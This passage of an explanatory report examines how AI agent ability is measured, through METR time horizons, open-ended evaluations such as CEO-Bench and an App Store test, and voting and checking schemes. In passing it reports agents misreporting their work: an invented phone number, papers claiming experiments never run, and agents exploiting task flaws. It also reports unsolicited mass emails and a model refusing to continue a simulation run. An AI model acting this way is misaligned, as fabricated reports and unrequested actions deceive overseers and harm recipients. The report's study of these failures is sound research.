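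Faisal's article gives no success rate for the working-week figure, but METR's headline horizons use 50%. If that applies here, the agent would fail about half the time on tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon would be much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, and GPT-5's was between a fifth and a sixth. At those ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours. This range is an extrapolation from older models, not a measurement of Astra.

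Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes, so the latest horizons depend partly on judgements about how long people would take. METR's earlier intervals were already wide. In January, it put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. "A working week" is best read as a rough figure, especially since the task suite has just changed.

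### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The logistic curve describes METR's results but doesn't explain them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. He suggested that an agent has about the same hazard rate, which is the risk of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, during every minute of the time a human would need for the task.

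Success then falls exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has only a 25% chance of completing both. That is why the ability to do a day's work half the time doesn't amount to the ability to do two days' work.

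Compounding errors would produce this pattern if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model also predicts that the horizon for a higher success rate *q* is ln(*q*) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. That is about a third of the 50% horizon at 80% success, a seventh at 90%, a seventieth at 99% and a seven-hundredth at 99.9%. METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at a quarter of its 50% horizon, and Ord considered the difference from the predicted third to be within the margin of error.

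The constant-hazard pattern fit people less well. The human testers in METR's data succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis for agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credited an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data:

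*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*λt*)^*k*)

The parameter *λ* sets the overall level of the hazard, and *k* sets how the hazard changes as a task goes on. It is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. At that value, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard one hour in. For people, *k* was about 0.37, so their hazard fell faster.

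Newer models had a lower *λ*, which made them less likely to fail at every task length, but their *k*, which sets the shape of the decline, had hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a strong 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its *k* to be more human. Hamilton instead estimated a *k* close to the other agents' and a *λ* close to people's. This surprised Ord, who thought the small amount of data for any one model might explain it.

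A falling hazard needn't mean that an agent becomes steadier as it works. METR's success rates are based on whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant for each task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half had a half-life of eight hours, 29% of attempts would fail in the first hour. In the ninth hour, only 9% of the remaining attempts would fail, because nearly all of them would be on the easier tasks.

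Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and later evidence makes it more plausible. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often an agent's repeated runs on the same task all had the same result. If the logistic model's fitted probabilities were right and runs were independent, this would happen for about 60% of the sets of runs, but it happened for 83% in METR's data. Much of the risk therefore depends on the particular combination of agent and task, not just on the task's length.

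### What a 16-hour horizon implies at 99% reliability

The table compares three possible success curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The logistic curve uses a slope at which doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, as it roughly did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours |
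| 90% horizon | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Success on 32-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on 64-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The Weibull and logistic curves nearly agree on tasks longer than 16 hours, but their horizons for 99% success differ by a factor of about 12. Ord reports a factor of 20, which corresponds to a slightly steeper logistic curve. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted METR's data only slightly better than the Weibull. Ord still leans towards the Weibull, which he considers more plausible before looking at the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

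*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a constant-hazard curve with METR's logistic one on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. They could still differ on the rare failures on short tasks, so this comparison doesn't settle which curve is better either.

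Researchers would need many short tasks with almost no faults to choose between the curves. On a 14-minute task, the example agent would fail about 1% of the time with a constant hazard and about 5% with the Weibull curve. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct work on 3% of tasks, the constant-hazard agent would appear to fail about 4% of the time, which would be hard to distinguish from the Weibull curve's 5%. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

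Extending a curve this far is risky, as the human figures show. With *k* at 0.37 and the same 16-hour horizon, a person's 99% horizon would be less than one second, which is implausible for skilled professionals. The estimate of *k* comes mainly from tasks on which success is far from certain, and it may not apply to tasks that people almost always complete.

The choice of curve matters most when nobody checks the agent's work. Out of a thousand 14-minute tasks, the agent would fail about 10 under a constant hazard and about 53 under the Weibull curve. If an employee reviews every result, the 43 additional failures mostly mean extra corrections. Without a reviewer, they could reach customers or corrupt records before anyone notices.

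With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given task length about 22 months after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, but about 37 months after it under the Weibull curve. Both figures assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Even if METR is right, we can't tell from the growth rate how far the 99% horizon is behind the 50% horizon now.

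A company can test an agent on the task it intends to hand over without settling this dispute first. If 300 independent runs on representative cases produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That is much stronger evidence about short, unsupervised work than a 50% horizon measured on someone else's long tasks.

### How well does human time measure difficulty?

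METR fits its logistic curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, using one flexible curve for all the models. The result was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for an agent than a 3-minute one.

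A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. The short tasks that would most help researchers choose between a constant hazard and a Weibull curve also fall in the flat stretch, where length is a poor guide to difficulty.

A flexible curve can fit quirks in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs by dividing METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both their statistical models predicted better than the logistic baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's researchers had tried flexible curves earlier without success, probably because they fitted a separate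 curve for each AI model.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Their preferred statistical model gives each AI model an ability score without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores nearly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability at software tasks, even where its conversion into minutes is misleading.

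The conversion is least certain for the newest models. The older suite included tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warned in October 2026 that longer tasks might not follow the same line, because difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply. METR's November suite includes tasks in that longer range, but their human times are mostly estimates, so errors in either the estimates or the assumed line could distort its longest horizons.

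METR also treats each human time as exact, although people vary widely and many tasks have only a few successful attempts. It leaves out failed attempts, which can make a task look quicker than it is, because slow workers may give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that an error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 40-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours.

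The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, and the rate of growth doesn't change. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. Someone forecasting when agents will handle tasks of a given length can therefore tolerate such an error more easily than a company deciding what to delegate today.

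An error in the human times that grows with task length could still change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR did, the human times for long tasks are too short compared with the rest, and true growth is faster than the chart shows.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR adopted a new task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though most of the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The estimate is robust to errors in timing people, but less so to the choice of tasks. The November update changed the tasks again.

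These figures may not apply to ordinary work. METR's established suite consists mainly of self-contained software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR's researchers applied the method to video understanding, how long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of agents' success.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's in-house figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

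The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam inferred the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, rather than using METR's direct measurements. He also discusses the objection that employees may ask for things no agent could do with the information available. If 15% of requests were impossible at every length, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant hazard, this would cut its 80% horizon by almost three quarters, which would still explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap. METR itself found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

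## How well do agents do open-ended work?

METR's tasks are mostly well specified, so they are a poor guide to how well an agent decides what to build, which question to study or when a result is good enough. Other researchers have tested those abilities with real projects, unanswered research questions and simulated companies, and the results vary sharply by type of task. In November 2026, the best agents had a score to improve on a set of scientific problems, and they beat expert solutions on more than 80% of them. In two studies from the preceding months, agents had to write research papers with no such score, and none of the papers met the experts' standard.

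### Why benchmarks mislead in both directions

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. It needs precisely stated tasks, a program that can grade the answers, and attempts cheap enough to repeat many times. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that these requirements can make agents look better or worse than they are.

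If a program can grade a task, developers can also train models on it, so a model may have practised on problems very like the ones in a benchmark. Harbor, for example, is a platform for both running agent benchmarks and reinforcement learning. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work, such as unclear requests and unexpected events.

The grading program may also check too little. In SWE-bench, agents fix bugs in public software projects, and automated tests check the fixes. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the projects' maintainers would reject most of the fixes that pass, because working code can still be hard to maintain. In follow-up work to its first time-horizon study, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic scoring alone. That finding predates the models of autumn 2026, which may have narrowed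 the gap. It is still a reason not to assume that an agent with a time horizon of a working week can produce a week's worth of finished, usable work.

Evidence from OpenAI supports this. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 the company found its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original suite. Naam calculated that OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. METR's original tasks were easier to do as well as easier to check, so vague goals can't explain the whole difference.

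Benchmarks can also underestimate what agents can do. Researchers who run hundreds of attempts can't spend much on each one. By contrast, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 on a single project in which Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. An agent may also fail a task in a web benchmark because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, even if it could have done the rest of the task.

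Expensive demonstrations can also be hard to interpret. The compiler was impressive as sustained work on a well-defined task, but users complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", the simplest standard program, without extra set-up. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the public argument about the project arose because nobody had specified whether it was meant to show sustained work or usable software.

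### Delivering a finished product

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a test in which researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People can help the agent past incidental obstacles, and the researchers study the record of its actions instead of relying on an average score. The group set up a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store.

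Programming was a small part of the job. The agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, complete Apple's forms and submit everything to reviewers whom the researchers didn't control. It built and submitted a breathing exercise app in 45 minutes for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and by then the bill had reached about $1,000 because the harness woke the agent every five minutes to check for a reply. Partway through, the agent began using subagents and shorter memory files for these checks without being told to, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

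The agent made two main errors. It couldn't find login details that the team had given it earlier, and it sent Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told the agent that it was being evaluated, which may be why it used a fictional number. They found the fake number only when they reviewed the logs. The published app also has a sound switch that doesn't work, and one screenshot in its listing has formatting errors. None of this affected the result, because the agent only had to get the app published to succeed.

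People stepped in five times, but the researchers counted only one of these interventions, over lost login details, as avoidable. Apple's requirements or flaws in the set-up, including a harness crash, caused the other four. The team had also spent about eight hours preparing accounts and permissions. Excusing such help makes sense if the aim is to learn what agents may soon do alone, but a company using the agent today would need someone available for all five interventions.

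A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence it rules out only success rates below 5%. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could respond to objections. Kapoor and colleagues warn against using evaluations like this to rank models, since the variation between runs may be larger than the difference between agents.

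Human help can also determine whether an agent succeeds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators had two coding agents try to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and exploited flaws in the task to produce results that only looked like solutions, but one succeeded with guidance from people.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

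The index's sixteenfold rise in 13 months is the strongest evidence that agents can improve quickly at work whose quality is a matter of judgement. But even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five. The index also measures only how well agents carry out a client's brief, not whether they could have written it.

### Research with and without a score

*REE* (Xuan, 2026) tested agents on 100 research problems from five areas of science. For each problem, an agent started with a working solution and had up to 12 hours to improve it, and the benchmark scored the result against an established expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average, both agents overtook the experts within two hours, mostly by tailoring or combining established methods.

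Xuan describes the problems as open-ended, and the agents did have a wide choice of methods. But their goal was to improve a score, so they didn't have to decide which question to ask or what evidence would answer it.

Agents did have to make those decisions in a later CRUX experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and it couldn't look up the findings because they weren't online. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

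Earlier projects had sent agents' papers to conferences for anonymous review, but such review is an unreliable measure of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*, describes two projects given to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One was to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to detect faults in a type of neural network. For each project, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, processors for experiments and full access to the web. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors it couldn't solve, and it noticed some of its own fabrications.

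The human authors nevertheless gave the first paper 2 out of 6 overall and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found that the choice of data and experiments had no principled basis and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The highest mark was 3 out of 4, for the first paper's originality.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and an agent that fails twice could still have a true success rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. The graders also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they invite other experts to judge the material they have released. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. According to Huxiu, some outside experts still think a more tightly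 constrained harness would solve part of the problem.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested the same kind of work on a larger scale. Scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories each supplied a direction for follow-up research from their own unpublished work, and the conditions a paper on it had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. That standard is demanding, and a paper that missed one condition might still have been useful. More seriously, 114 of the papers (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

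The two agents that did so well in *REE* are newer than those in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, so ordinary progress may explain part of the difference in results. Narayanan, who worked on both CRUX experiments, thinks agents may soon overcome their limits in creativity and judgement.

### Choosing what is worth doing

The suite METR published in November 2026 included two tests of the judgement a researcher needs to decide whether an experiment is worth the time. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

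The same article contains a more favourable verdict. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article doesn't reconcile the two verdicts, but both can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of METR's report that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

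Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, published in August 2026, tests research judgement by asking a model to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It then compares the model's choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing but well below the human estimate. The experts' labels are also disputable, since humans don't always agree with them.

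Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The sample was too small to show that models had become worse, but the results gave no sign that advances in programming and mathematics had made them better at choosing between proposals.

### Running a company for 500 days

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu at Princeton University built *CEO-Bench* (2026) to test agents on decisions whose effects take time to appear. An agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research, provides customer support and negotiates with large clients. It has to infer how satisfied customers are and what they would pay from cancellations, support requests and posts on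 a simulated social network. Competitors and the business cycle keep changing the market.

The company pays its costs immediately but collects revenue only on billing dates, and the effects of a bad decision may not show until customers leave weeks later. If the company's cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. Otherwise, the score is the cash left on the last day.

The Decoder reports results for 14 models, with three runs each. Only three models ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with: Claude Fable 5 with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. A set of simple rules that used no language model finished with $15.76 million, more than the other 11 models. The researchers roughly estimate the highest achievable result at $2.2 billion.

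The leading models' best runs on *CEO-Bench* overstate how well they usually do. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Fable 5 was the only model to finish above the starting capital more than once, but it refused to continue one run, and Opus 4.8 handled some of its requests in the others. *CEO-Bench* has since added newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still tests each model in three runs with the same random seed, the number that determines chance events in the simulation. A strategy could therefore do well only because it suits that one version of the market.

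*CEO Arena* (2026) partly answers that objection. Its agents run competing companies in the same market, and the main comparison covers 27 markets and three random seeds. A fixed set of rules came fourth, ahead of five of the eight language models, and never went bankrupt. The designers chose the rules by searching through 75 simulated worlds, so the models faced a well-tuned opponent. Still, the rules couldn't reason about anything new, and most of the models did worse even though they could.

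Slow feedback may not be the main obstacle. When the Princeton researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, although a shorter run also leaves less time for investments to pay off. The harness also affected results. GPT-5.5 in Codex and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code acted far less often and performed worse than in the researchers' own harness, perhaps because those products' built-in instructions are meant for programming.

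### What each test leaves open

The table compares five of these tests by the properties that make a task more or less open-ended.

| Test | Goal | Test of success | Feedback | Range of actions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REE | A better score | Comparison with an expert solution | Within hours, from experiments | Any change to the solution | The agent can discard them |
| TASTE | Pick the better proposal | Experts' labels | None | Two choices | No consequences |
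| iPhone app | Publication | Apple's approval | Ten days | A whole computer, email and the web | Some reach Apple |
| CEO-Bench | Cash after 500 days | Calculated by the simulation | Weeks of simulated time | 34 tools | Bankruptcy is final |
| Shadow evaluations | Answer a research question | Judgement of the original authors | Quick from experiments; the authors' verdict only at the end | A whole computer and the web | Mostly wasted time and money |

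Agents did best in *REE*, where the goal was exact and they could try again quickly. They did worse in *CEO-Bench*, where the goal was also exact but some information was hidden and decisions affected one another for months. In the shadow evaluations, agents also had to decide what would count as a convincing answer, and they failed even though they could handle the engineering.

Narayanan expects this division to persist in office work generally. He thinks people will hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and keep the essential, hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are of the first kind, since a client has already turned a need into a brief.

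None of these tests is as open as telling a refund agent to "keep customers happy".

### How the agents go wrong

Agents sometimes fail because they lose track of instructions. In the shadow evaluations, they ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. Both papers would have failed the conference's technical requirements. Developers can probably fix much of this in the harness, since a program can count pages and hours.

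Weak judgement is harder to catch. The agents understood the research questions and proposed directions close to those of the human authors. But they ruled out their own hypotheses using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the results as substantial findings even though the experiments were too small to support them. Every step ran correctly, so a check for software errors would have found nothing.

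Agents also made poor use of the feedback they got. In the shadow evaluations, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. These reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed course, though they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

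*CEO-Bench* found a similar pattern. Opus 4.7 mostly reacted to setbacks by cutting costs, which kept the company in business but never made it profitable. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept trying new strategies as conditions changed, and were better than average at forecasting cash and noticing competitors' moves. Neither was dependable, but the comparison suggests that models already differ in how well they use slow feedback.

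Some agents do things that nobody asked for. The invented phone number is a minor example. In AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The false claims in Welleck's study are more serious, because a reader who trusted the papers would have believed in experiments that never took place.

An agent can do such things and still pass a test of the final result, as the app's approval shows. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that a separate agent monitor the work as it happens. People can examine the logs afterwards, but the logs of a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so reviewers cannot be sure of finding every unwanted action.

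## Can a reliable system be built from an agent that makes mistakes?

Engineers often build dependable systems from parts that fail. Digital networks lose and flip bits, and error-correcting codes repair the messages. A developer can handle an agent's mistakes similarly, by splitting the work into small steps, repeating each step and taking a vote, checking the results, retrying failures, undoing damage, or having the agent stop and ask a person. These methods can make a system far more reliable than the model inside it, but each works only on certain kinds of task.

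### Splitting the work into small steps

A model is more likely to succeed when it has one simple task and sees only the information it needs. *Predictable task execution*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, recommends giving each agent one narrow job with fixed input and output formats. The retailer's refund agent could become three model calls: one to find the order, one to decide whether the claim meets the policy, and one to draft the reply. An ordinary program would calculate the refund amount.

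Errors can still compound when a task is split into short steps, but each step has few possible answers, so a program can compare several attempts at it and catch a mistake before later steps build on it.

### Repeating and voting

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time when it decides whether to grant a refund. If it decides each case three times, with independent errors, and we take the majority answer, that answer is right when all three attempts are right (0.9³ = 72.9%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%), a total of 97.2%. Five attempts raise this to 99.1%.

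Voting lowers accuracy on cases that the agent gets wrong more often than right. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote among three attempts is right 35% of the time, and a vote among five is right 32% of the time.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without error. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, got about 0.22% of steps wrong in trials, which would mean about 2,300 errors over the whole puzzle.

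The system repeats four operations for every move:

1. It sends the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It discards any answer that is too long (over 750 tokens) or in the wrong format.
3. It collects more answers until one has three votes more than any other.
4. It records the winning move and uses the resulting position for the next call.

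If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

where *k* is the lead required. The chance of completing *s* steps is this figure raised to the power *s*. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, a lead of two votes would give less than a 1% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, while a lead of three gives about 99%.

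The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total cost is roughly proportional to *s* ln *s*. At the same error rate, a lead of four votes would be enough for a 95% chance of completing a billion steps. Meyerson and colleagues projected a cost of about $3,500 for the million-step puzzle. GPT-4.1 nano costs less per token, but it got 36% of steps wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes and cost about $42,000.

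Cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because a call counts towards the right answer only if every step in it is right. By the researchers' formula, asking GPT-4.1 mini for 1,000 moves at a time would cost about six times as much as asking for one, and asking for 10,000 would cost more than two billion times as much.

The model's mistakes were also close to independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Discarding long and badly formatted answers helped, since these often came from muddled reasoning and made it more likely that two attempts at a step would both fail. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 votes to settle.

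The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt gave a complete strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each step had exactly one right answer, which the researchers knew in advance, and the model needed only the previous move and the current position to find it. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the result as flawless execution of "a known plan". A short conventional program could have solved the puzzle, but the aim was to test whether a language model could carry out so many steps.

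In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let agents choose the steps. The agents voted on how to break up multiplication problems as well as on the answers. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is an advance on following a fixed plan, though multiplication has well-known methods and exact answers.

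A second puzzle shows that step-by-step voting can easily fail even when the plan is known. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the full strategy for Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only reinforced those mistakes. With voting on each move, the model solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side and 16% with 12. It failed with 13, which takes only 195 moves.

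Pushkin and Abbé got past some of these hard moves by making the steps larger, so the smallest possible steps are not always the best. When attempts disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from the current position and from earlier ones, and the system counted votes for the current move across those predictions. Looking ahead could reveal that a move led nowhere. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the 13-piece puzzles.

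### When attempts share their mistakes

Attempts by the same model, or by similar models, often fail on the same cases. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, sets out a model of voting in which mistakes are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that attempts fail independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. For attempts that are each right 90% of the time, the model gives these majorities:

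| Correlation between mistakes | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

A correlation of 0.3 removes more than 60% of the gain from three attempts, and a correlation of 0.5 removes more than 80%. Measured correlations can be higher. In *Unanimously Bullish*, the trading calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models had a correlation of 0.96, so three votes were barely more useful than one.

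Another way to express the loss is as a number of effective votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the pattern also held on a task in which models chose the better of two responses.

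A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Using different prompts or different models doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt at competition mathematics did not improve the vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so voting may be less useful with better models. However, Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves in Checkers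 Jumping, which suggests that mixing models could still help there.

Shared mistakes may also be more common when a question has no list of options. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice answers, and all of the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions, so no method of voting or selecting among their answers could score above 87.3%. Multiple choice had hidden these shared failures, perhaps partly because at least one model in a large group will often guess the right option by luck.

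### Checking and retrying

A checker can find the one correct answer among many wrong ones, which a majority vote can't do. Its false-pass rate, the share of wrong results it accepts, limits what retries can achieve.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund claims and gets 20% right on each attempt. A checker accepts every correct result and a tenth of the wrong ones. In the first round, it passes 200 correct results and 80 wrong ones, and returns the other 720 claims for another attempt. In the second round, it passes 144 correct results and about 58 wrong ones. After enough rounds, every claim has passed, but only 714 of the results are correct.

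Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. If the checker accepts all correct results, accuracy after unlimited retries approaches

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the worker's success rate and *f* is the false-pass rate. The table applies several false-pass rates to workers of different ability. The last two come from Iyengar's analysis of older models, such as GPT-4o.

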